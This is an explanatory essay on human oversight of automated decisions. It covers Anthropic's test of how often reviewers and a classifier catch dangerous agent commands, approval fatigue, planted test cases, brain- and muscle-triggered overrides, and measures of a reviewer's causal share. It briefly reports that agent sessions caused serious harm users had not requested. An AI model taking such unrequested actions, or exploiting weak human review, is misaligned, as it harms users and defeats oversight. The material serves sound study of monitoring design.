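Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

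Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers stopped a command that the classifier missed, and the reverse, so readers can work out the full breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

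If the testers had reviewed every command after the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall catch rate of 13.6%. A human backup may therefore add less protection than that overall rate suggests, because the cases that software misses can also be hard for people.

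Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. One would expect this pattern from approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, differences between sessions could account for some of the decline.

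The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful and would know more about what a command could damage. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each stopped, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would also catch all the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but those actions came from a different source.

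Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The gap in the controlled test is large enough that the classifier would probably still be better than most users at spotting obviously dangerous commands, but the exact figure of 13.6% is much less likely to hold for people protecting their own work.

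### Approval rate and catch rate

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. The controlled study supports that interpretation, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. If 300 of 10,000 items are bad, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects 3% of items at random would both approve 97%.

| Reviewer | Bad items stopped | Good items rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
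|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Random | 9 | 291 | 97% | 3% |

More generally, if *b* is the share of bad items, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good items that the reviewer rejects, then

rejection rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

When 3% of items are bad (*b* = 3%) and the rejection rate is also 3%, a reviewer who rejects 1% of good items catches about 68% of bad ones, while one who rejects 2% of good items catches about 35%. A company usually knows only the rejection rate, so it can't work out the catch rate.

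The approval rate can also stay nearly the same when users start catching far fewer dangerous prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, they reject 300, but only one or two of these are dangerous. If users stopped catching dangerous prompts, the approval rate would hardly change.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single prompts. They engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they could still overlook a dangerous step in one they accept. As with single prompts, only the catch rate would show whether they notice the danger.

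Some actions never reach a reviewer, so approval rates don't include them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### Distrust after false alarms

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good items, particularly after a long run of false alarms. Human factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events mainly reduce reliance, so people check the underlying data themselves and have less attention for their other work.

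It isn't clear whether an aid does more harm by missing conflicts or by raising false alarms. Rovira and Parasuraman found a weak tendency for controllers to perform worse when the aid missed conflicts, while some other experiments have found the reverse. The controllers also felt more confident about working without an aid after using an imperfect one.

Distrust is hard to detect from a reviewer's accuracy. If 19 out of 20 queued halts are false alarms, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 95% of the time but misses every real danger. Under a consent rule, where a halt needs the reviewer's approval, a reviewer who has stopped believing the alarms can ignore them, and the real dangers go ahead. Under a veto rule, where a halt takes effect unless the reviewer objects, distrust does damage only if the reviewer makes the effort to object.

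People who say they distrust a system may follow it anyway. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with an ethical dilemma, participants often doubted that a computer program could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. But these were their own accounts of their reasoning. The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

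One possible remedy is a likelihood alert, which shows how probable the danger is instead of only sounding or staying silent. A reviewer could then dismiss a 5% warning without losing trust in a 90% one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alerts, calls for more research into whether this works. Likelihood alerts would also require accurate probabilities.

### What improves review

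Telling people to check has little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do much the same simulated task, alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, while others learned that they must. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction. Neither the stricter training nor the word on the screen made a significant difference.

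A third form of training explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, so they caught 57% rather than 36%. They missed just as many events when the aid gave no warning. The experiment lasted a single session, so it didn't test whether the benefit would last through months of routine work.

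Working in pairs didn't help either, although the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A second reviewer with no other duties might do better. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Holding reviewers accountable in this way may help where they have the time and information to do the job, but it would be unfair to those who don't.

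#### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers for their own judgement first should stop the software's answer from influencing it. But everyone in the aircraft and drone experiments judged first, so there was no comparison group to show whether this helped. Holbrook and colleagues' results show that judging first isn't enough, since most people gave up their own answer when the robot disagreed.

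*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice, such as having them decide first, reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that relied on user satisfaction might remove the most effective designs.

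In the example of the 200 agents, the screen could show the operator what an agent is about to do, and the operator could decide whether to stop it before seeing the model's draft. This takes longer than approving a finished command, so it suits agents that can wait. It would also produce a record of the operator's own judgements, which the company could compare with the model's.

#### Independent information

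To check a recommendation, reviewers need some evidence that doesn't come from the model. For the operator, this might be a list of the files the agent is about to delete, taken directly from the file system. But having the evidence is not enough. The students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

A stronger version shows the evidence without a recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than those without any, while pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder suggested using displays that describe the situation instead of recommending an action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Removing the recommendation also gives up the benefit of good advice, so it makes most sense where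 following a wrong recommendation would be much worse than deciding slowly.

#### Planted test cases

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch bad items by planting some in the queue, as Anthropic did in its study. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real.

Planted items may also improve performance, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, compared with 7% when half of them did. In a queue where one item in 100 is bad, planting ten bad items for every 100 real ones would raise the share of bad items to 10% and increase the reviewer's workload by a tenth.

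Measuring a high catch rate takes many tests. A reviewer would have to catch 59 planted items in a row before a company could be 95% confident that the true rate was above 95%. At one test per working day, this takes about 12 weeks. The planted items also have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. The software must never run a planted command, even if the reviewer approves it.

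#### Fewer and larger decisions

Anthropic's figures suggest that people would review better if they had less to review. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they went through more approval prompts, and users push back far more often on plans than on single commands. Approving one plan could replace dozens of prompts.

A plan leaves out details, so a user who approves a general clean-up may not expect a force-push. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for approval of the plan, and again before any irreversible step. The second request would be rare enough for people to take seriously, if the software can identify which steps are irreversible.

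Anthropic hasn't published how often people catch dangerous commands when reviewing plans, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It could measure this by hiding the same dangerous commands in plans and counting how many testers notice them.

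## Machines that act on an intention before the person moves

After a reviewer has decided, pressing a button or a brake pedal still takes time. Some experimental systems try to save that time by detecting the decision from the reviewer's brain or muscle activity and carrying it out for them. The override prepared in advance is the movement the reviewer was about to make, and they may not know that they have given the signal that triggers it.

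### Braking from brain signals

When the car in front brakes hard, a driver can take about a second to start slowing down effectively, even if they decided to brake several hundred milliseconds before that. Part of the delay comes from moving the foot between pedals. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) reviews two attempts to shorten this delay using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

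In the first study, which Stefan Haufe and colleagues published in 2011, 18 people in a driving simulator followed another car at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind it. Every 20 to 40 seconds the lead car braked sharply, and they had to brake at once to avoid a crash. The researchers recorded EEG, muscle activity in the right leg and pedal movements, then trained a classifier to distinguish these emergencies from normal driving. With the brain and muscle signals, it detected emergency braking 130 milliseconds earlier than with the pedals alone. At 100 km/h this shortens the stopping distance by 3.66 metres. Haufe, quoted by the technology site Gizmag, attributed the gain mainly to EEG.

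For a car braking at 8 m/s², roughly a hard stop on a dry road, those 3.66 metres could be the difference between stopping just in time and hitting something at about 28 km/h.

Haufe, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed test track and got similar results (*Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving*, 2014). But emergencies were much more frequent in these experiments than on an ordinary journey, where even a small error rate would cause frequent false alarms. A detector that checked once a second and gave a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would brake needlessly three or four times an hour. Blankertz and colleagues mention a milder use for the early signal, tightening the seat belts, which does little harm if the signal is wrong.

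The EEG pattern combined a response to seeing the brake lights, a response to recognising that they mattered, and preparation for moving the leg. The classifier therefore relied partly on signs that the driver had noticed an emergency and partly on signs that they were about to brake. A driver who noticed the same emergency but chose to steer around the other car would probably produce some of the same pattern.

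### The point of no return

Preparation for a movement appears in EEG as the readiness potential, a slow change over the brain's motor areas that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. If this signal always led to a movement, a machine that acted on it would only save time. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether it always does in a 2016 experiment, which Blankertz and colleagues review.

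Ten people played a game against a computer. They won a point by pressing a floor button with one foot while a light was green, and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers used EEG recordings from this stage to train a classifier, which then turned the light red whenever it predicted a press. Players won about two thirds of the rounds against random timing and about one third against the classifier.

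They could still change their minds, however. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles became active, they hardly ever moved. If it turned red later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. In 40% of the rounds, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement, which suggests that the computer often predicted movements early enough for people to cancel them.

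*Probing for Intentions* compares this with an earlier estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before a movement. Blankertz and colleagues expect this point to vary between movements and say it may be impossible to locate in a single case. They warn against triggering critical actions from such signals, because acting sooner removes the person's chance to reconsider.

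The braking system acts only 130 milliseconds before the pedal moves, and the driver's leg starts moving before the pedal does. So on average, the driver has probably passed the point of no return when the system acts. Passing that point commits the driver only to starting the movement, and they can still stop their foot before it reaches the brake. If the car has already braked hard, though, it may have surprised the driver behind.

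Researchers also disagree about whether the readiness potential reflects a decision. Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes Benjamin Libet's finding that the signal started about 350 milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. Many took this as evidence that the brain decides first. Schurger and colleagues later proposed that the build-up may reflect fluctuations in background brain activity. If they are right, a machine that acts on the early part of the signal will sometimes carry out a movement the person would never have made.

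### Moving a finger with electricity

Electrical muscle stimulation passes a current through the skin to make a muscle contract. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) tested how much it can speed up people's reactions before they lose their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action themselves. Twelve people tapped a touchscreen as soon as a target appeared. Electrodes on the forearm also made the ring finger tap, at a random time between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. People rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

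When the stimulation coincided with the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to people's normal reaction time, the average was 6.81, but the stimulation no longer saved any time. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings in between, which can be written as

A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g − g₀)))

where *A* is the sense of agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and *g* is the time gained in milliseconds. The constant *k*, 0.017, sets how steeply agency falls, and *g*₀, 77.6 milliseconds, is the gain at which it reaches one half. They recommended a gain of 80 milliseconds. For someone who normally reacts in 280 milliseconds, and with 40 milliseconds for the stimulation to produce a tap, the machine has to act 160 milliseconds after the target appears (280 − 80 − 40).

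The paper's subtitle describes this as faster reaction "without compromising agency", which is too strong. At a gain of 80 milliseconds, the agency curve has fallen about halfway, equivalent to a rating of about 4 out of 7. Ratings averaged 5.13 for gains of up to 80 milliseconds and 1.89 for a gain of 160 milliseconds.

A second experiment, with 12 other people, separated the machine's contribution from the person's. When the stimulation came 160 milliseconds after the target, the researchers found no significant difference in participants' speed between when they tried to tap and when they relaxed their hand, so the machine seems to have produced the tap in both cases. But participants gave an average rating of 1.1 when they relaxed and significantly higher ratings when they tried to tap. In the first experiment, the machine had acted first in many of the trials that one participant rated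 7, but the participant said of those taps, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS" (the stimulation).

People had only one thing to do in these experiments. Kasahara and colleagues deliberately excluded any choice, because people often rationalise their choices afterwards.

### When the machine picks the answer

Tajima and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Touch is This?*, added a choice. Fifteen people did a version of the Stroop test, in which the word "blue" appears in red and the word "red" in blue. They were told to touch either a particular word or a particular colour, using the left hand for one answer and the right hand for the other. On their own, they took about half a second and were correct 77% of the time. Electrodes on both arms then forced the correct or incorrect answer 100 to 600 milliseconds after the words appeared.

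When the person and the machine gave the same answer, people felt more agency the later the machine acted, much as in the earlier experiments. They also felt more agency when the answer was right than when it was wrong, even when the timing was the same. When the answers differed, the ratings depended mainly on whether the person or the machine had touched the screen first, and people could generally tell which had.

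If reviewers react in the same way, they will tend to remember a good override as their own decision and a bad one as the machine's, so their accounts of who decided will depend partly on the outcome.

The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers had to infer what each person had chosen. If only one side of the screen registered a touch, they counted the person and the machine as agreeing. Someone who was about to touch the other side, but stopped when the machine moved first, would also count as agreeing. Since people usually knew the right answer, such cases would be more common when the machine forced a wrong one, and could explain some of the lower ratings.

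### Waiting for the muscle's own signal

The device in *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) waits until forearm sensors detect the electrical activity that precedes a muscle's contraction, so it doesn't have to guess what the person will do. It then stimulates the same muscle within about 0.3 milliseconds. This still saves time because the current makes the muscle contract faster than the person's own nerve signals do. In a simple tapping task with 12 people, the device reduced the average reaction time from 198.6 to 175.3 milliseconds.

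The participants then did a task in which a green light meant tap and a red light meant do nothing. Tanaka and colleagues compared their device with stimulation at a fixed time, following the method of Kasahara and colleagues.

| | Muscle-triggered | Fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rating on green lights | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Agency rating on red lights | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |

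Half of the lights were red, so a machine that always taps would be right about half the time. People rarely managed to resist the fixed-time stimulation. Three said it made them less engaged in the task, and one of them "just stopped paying attention". Reviewers who learn that their vetoes usually arrive too late might also disengage.

The muscle-triggered device also mistakenly stimulated people who said they had not intended to move. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* suggests one possible reason. Muscle activity sometimes rises even when people successfully stop themselves, and they visibly move only if the activity passes a certain level. A device that amplifies the first sign of activity could turn some of these abandoned movements into taps. It would still make this mistake far less often than a device that takes no input from the person.

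Brain signals appear earlier than muscle signals but are harder to read. Tanaka and colleagues cite a system that used EEG to trigger muscle stimulation, with false-positive and false-negative rates of up to about 30%.

### The piano that played itself

In *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (2022), Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues studied people paralysed from the neck down who had electrodes implanted in the posterior parietal cortex, a brain region involved in planning movements. One participant used her implant to play a virtual piano by imagining finger movements. She said that sometimes "the keys just automatically hit themselves" without her thinking about it.

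To find out where the early signals came from, the researchers gave her another task and let her choose whether to take part in each round before she knew which movement it would require. If she had chosen to take part, activity related to the movement appeared as soon as she learned what it was, but if she had opted out, that activity was absent or quickly faded. Aflalo and colleagues concluded that the early activity resulted from her earlier choice to do the task. The same explanation could apply to the piano, since she had chosen to play the tune before she felt herself start each note.

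This resembles prior authorisation and has the same weakness. A person who has agreed to a task may still want to choose when to act, or to stop halfway. Aflalo and colleagues redesigned the decoder so that the decoded movements matched the time of her conscious intention. Electrode placement also matters. EPFL's *Primary motor cortex and free will* reports that, in one participant, neurons in the primary motor cortex fired at the same time as the person felt the intention to move.

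Companies will have to decide how early their implants should act. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, the implant company Synchron can detect a signal that occurs just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, says correcting the mistake automatically would be faster but would mean acting on the user's behalf.

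Designers of speech implants face a choice much like the one between a consent rule and a veto rule. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* distinguishes a separate "go" command, which lets users reject words before the device speaks them, from a command that only stops speech already under way. Requiring a "go" command for every word would make continuous speech impossible, so the paper considers a veto for continuous speech. But a listener may hear a wrong word before the user stops it.

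### Speeding up a decision or replacing it

The braking detector and the muscle-triggered device are both meant to speed up the action a person has already decided to take, whereas stimulation at a fixed time can replace a decision the person has not yet made. The two approaches look identical when the person wants the action the machine produces, so they are best compared when the person decides not to act. On red lights, fixed-time stimulation usually caused a tap anyway, while the muscle-triggered device usually did not.

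The amount of time saved can also indicate whether a system is making part of the person's decision. Once a person has decided, a system can save time only by acting before they finish moving. This saved about 23 milliseconds for a finger movement and 130 milliseconds for a foot changing pedals. Any much larger saving has to come from the time the person spends perceiving the situation or deciding what to do. A system that lets a reviewer respond a second sooner is almost certainly making part of the decision for them.

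It can still be right for a device to replace a person's decision, as when it pulls their hand away from a hot object, but the device's designer can't then claim that the person made the decision at the time.

### Feeling in control

When it is obvious who did what, people's sense of agency is fairly accurate. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people without flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft that had to avoid other traffic. At the lowest of four levels of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it and pressed a button to engage it. The software took over one more of these steps at each level, until at the highest level participants only watched. They rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and the ratings fell with each increase in automation.

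At the third level, the software chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. This is a consent rule, but participants felt less like the cause of the result than when they had set the heading themselves. As automation increased, they also judged the delay between engaging the command and seeing the result to be longer. Psychologists take this as a sign of a weaker sense of agency, because people usually perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is.

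Berberian and colleagues note that people's judgements of control often fail to match their actual control when it is unclear who is acting. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), people moved a cursor left or right by imagining clenching one hand, while software decoded their EEG. The researchers secretly delayed the cursor or reversed its direction, which usually made people feel less in control. But when someone was steering badly and the false feedback happened to correct the error, they could feel strongly in control, and the feeling could grow as the cursor's movement differed more from their brain signals.

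People can also mistake a failure to stop for a decision to act. Lavazza describes an experiment by Kühn and Brass in which people had to press a button as soon as a letter appeared. Sometimes a second signal then meant they could choose whether to press. Some participants later said they had decided to press, although their reaction times showed that they had been too late to stop. A reviewer who lets a countdown run out could make the same mistake and sincerely report having approved the item.

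People can also feel less in control than they are. In one condition of Kasahara and colleagues' second experiment, the current made the skin tingle but was too weak to move the finger. People made every tap themselves, yet they rated their feeling of control at 6.4 on average instead of 7. Asking reviewers whether they feel in control may reveal a badly designed screen, but the way to find out whether they are in control is to check whether the outcome changes when their decision does.

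### From finger taps to judgements

For most reviewers, moving is a small part of the work. In the earlier example with a 2.5-second window, only about 8% of vetoes arrive in time if the operator first has to understand the case. A device that saved the full 130 milliseconds would raise this to about 10%, and one that saved 23 milliseconds would add less than half a percentage point.

To save more, the machine would have to predict the operator's conclusion. Lavazza reviews brain-scan studies that predicted simple choices, such as which finger a person would move or which of two sums they would do, a few seconds before the person was aware of choosing. Tajima and colleagues cite researchers who see no evidence that this works for more complex decisions. An operator working out whether a folder holds live records or test data may not have looked at the necessary information yet, so there may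 be no conclusion in the brain to detect. The operator might reject even a correct forecast, since the air traffic controllers in Westin's experiment rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions.

The exact timings from these experiments shouldn't be applied to judgements. They come from groups of 10 to 20 people doing tasks with an obvious response, and people's sense of who moved a finger may have little to do with their sense of who made a complicated decision. The tendency to take credit for good outcomes has more support, because psychologists have also found it in many settings without muscle stimulation. The number of options probably matters as well. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one, which is close to the situation of someone whose screen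 shows a single drafted command.

The most useful result for a company with a review queue may be that people can fail to notice that a machine acted first. If the software halted an agent 80 milliseconds before the operator pressed the button, the operator might believe that they had stopped it. A log that recorded only "halted, operator confirmed" would support that belief. The company would need to record when the software acted, when the operator pressed the button, and which command the operator was trying to give.

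## Measuring how much the human adds to the outcome

If a log records what the software proposed and what then happened, an auditor can estimate how much the reviewer changed. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to do this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They measure the share of the outcome that someone who knew only the machine's output could not predict. They call this share the human's causal responsibility, which is separate from moral or legal responsibility.

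### Entropy and the causal share

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in units called bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. A coin with two heads has none, because nobody needs to see it land. A coin that lands heads 97% of the time has 0.19 bits, since a guess of heads is nearly always right. If *X* takes each value *x* with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

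The surprise of a result x, in bits, is −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is its probability. This is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 5 bits for 3%. Entropy is the average surprise.

Let *Y* be the machine's output and *X* the human's final choice. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the human's choice that remains, on average, for someone who knows the machine's output. Then

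causal share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the machine's output settles every choice, and 1 if the human's choices have no connection with it. The easiest way to find the top half of the fraction is

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken as a pair. A later preprint, Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, misprints the last term as H(X), which can change the answer a good deal. If a machine proposes a halt half the time and the operator carries out a random half of those halts and no others, the correct share is 62%, while the misprinted formula gives 85%.

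### The operator's 19%

Suppose the software proposes "halt" in half of the cases and "let run" in the other half, and the operator overrides each kind of proposal 3% of the time.

| | Operator halts the agent | Operator lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| Software proposes "halt" | 48.5% | 1.5% |
| Software proposes "let run" | 1.5% | 48.5% |

The proposal and the operator's choice have a joint entropy of 1.194 bits. Each has an entropy of 1 bit on its own, so the causal share is (1.194 − 1) / 1, or about 19%. This is much higher than the 3% departure rate because departures are rare and therefore surprising. An operator who departed 1% of the time would have a share of 8%, and one who departed 10% of the time would have a share of 47%.

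The result also depends on which decisions go into the calculation. In the earlier example, the 200 agents take 10,000 actions a day and the software queues 100 halts. Suppose the operator vetoes three of them. If the auditor counts only the 100 queued items, the formula gives the operator a causal share of 100%, because the software proposed the same thing every time and its proposals therefore explain none of the variation. Over all 10,000 actions, the share is about 2.5%. The lower figure is more useful because it includes the 9,900 actions that the software allowed without human review.

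### A weapon system with a human in the loop

Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target and leaves the final decision to an operator. One object in five is a target. The operator and the machine see different evidence, such as an optical image and an electromagnetic signal. The operator is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the machine is.

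The important quantity is sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. It equals the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for targets and non-targets. Douer and Meyer calculated an ideal operator's share at different levels of sensitivity.

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's causal share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Nearly 100% |
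| Equal, both low | 60% to 80% |
| Equal, both high | 40% to 60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The operator makes the final decision on every object but adds almost nothing to the outcome when the machine is much better, because a rational operator then nearly always agrees with it. Douer and Meyer conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

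The operator's share of the outcome is larger if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each mistake is. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10% if their thresholds are similar and between 40% and 50% if their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. A rational operator who considers wrongful strikes far worse than the designers did has good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

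The model gives the same share under a consent rule and a veto rule, because the operator weighs the same evidence in both cases and always answers in time.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Real operators behave differently from an ideal one, so Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments, mostly with engineering undergraduates at Tel Aviv University. Participants played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. Defective products tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed an automated aid's classification. Participants gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for rejecting a good product or two for accepting a defective one. They did 100 trials with each of two aids, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

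In the first experiment, the researchers made half of the 60 students "weak" and half "strong" by varying how hard the lengths were to tell apart. Each student worked with a weak aid, which classified 69% of products correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. The second experiment had 30 weak participants and two strong aids. One aid gave each kind of mistake the same weight as the participants did, while the other gave so much weight to missed defects that it flagged 65% of good products.

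After using each aid, participants rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant and aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak, with strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong, with weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong, with strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak, with strong aid (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
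| Weak, with strong aid that over-flagged | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages. But it was wrong by more than 30 percentage points in one situation that occurred in both experiments, where weak participants with a strong aid relied on their own judgement far more than they should have. In the first experiment, these participants reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the aid, while the aid alone reached 2.3, so they would have scored better by copying the aid's coloured square.

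This is the opposite of automation bias, so a large causal share can be a sign of poor decisions. Douer and Meyer attribute the bias to people overestimating their own ability. The students had a simple task and learned after every trial whether they were right, so the bias may be much larger or smaller for a reviewer who rarely finds out.

People's sense of how much they contributed closely followed their measured share across the six conditions. But it depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had added. A company that tells its reviewers the software is excellent may therefore make them feel less responsible, whatever they do.

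### Random vetoes and well-chosen ones

Neither entropy nor the approval rate reflects whether a departure was right. In a balanced queue, with as many "halt" as "let run" proposals and 3% of them wrong, a perfect reviewer and one who overrules 3% of items at random both have a causal share of 19%, although the random one nearly doubles the number of mistakes. An operator who tossed a coin for every decision would have a share of 100%. One who always did the opposite of what the software proposed would have a share of 0, because the software's output would predict every choice.

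A measure based on results avoids this problem. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines the value of information as how much it improves a rational decision maker's expected payoff. Random vetoes have no value under this definition. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies the idea to an experiment in which an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible value. People's own decisions contained about 15%, and their decisions with the AI's help about 30%. The method needs a known right answer for each case and a value for each kind of mistake, which a company may not have.

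### Averages, time and changing conditions

An average can also understate the importance of a rare veto. If an operator overrules one balanced proposal in 10,000, the causal share is about 0.15%, even if that veto kept the company's only copy of its customer records from being lost.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli dairy where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full container as empty. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels, while climbing up to check one costs 750 in lost production. Since more than 99.9% of alerts are correct, even an operator who thinks the container is full should obey the alert at these costs, so the operator's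 calculated share of responsibility is zero.

The researchers asked five employees about an imaginary case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility to the person in the story, while the other four assigned all or nearly all of it. Douer and colleagues think the managers misjudged someone who was right to trust the system.

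In the story, however, the shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts about four hours. Anyone who knew this would have had strong reason to doubt the alert. The share of zero is based on an operator with a fairly good memory and no way to ask a colleague. That may be a fair description of the job in general, but here a quick call to the shift manager could have saved the milk.

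If an auditor calculates the measure from the operator's clicks, it also counts a veto that arrives too late as much as one that works. The auditor should instead calculate it from what happened to the agent. Suppose the operator tries to overrule 3% of proposals but only 8% of these attempts arrive in time, as in the earlier example with a median response of 5 seconds. The share then falls from 19% to about 2.4%.

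The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If an operator overrules 6% of proposals in the morning and none in the afternoon, the operator's share falls from 33% to 0%. An auditor who combines the two halves of the day gets 19% again, which doesn't show that the operator stopped contributing in the afternoon. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilizes.

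Finally, the formula counts prior human authorisation, such as the choice of threshold, towards the machine's share. If the reviewer's share is 2%, the total human contribution may therefore be larger.

### Judging a single decision

After an accident, investigators want to know about one decision, not an average over many. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two further measures for this. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the action was given that information.

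In one example, a warning system reports a danger. The probability that the danger is real is 72% given the system's evidence alone, 1% given what the person can see, and 8% given both. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's than to the system's, so by this measure the person supplied 79% of the information. The person ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. Ignoring it was still entirely reasonable, because that choice had by far the better expected result. An operator who sees only the software's screen would score 0 for information, however carefully they studied it. In practice, investigators may struggle to work out what probability the person's own evidence supported.

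Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, take a different approach, which asks how close a person's act came to being decisive. They define the degree of responsibility of an act that helped cause an outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

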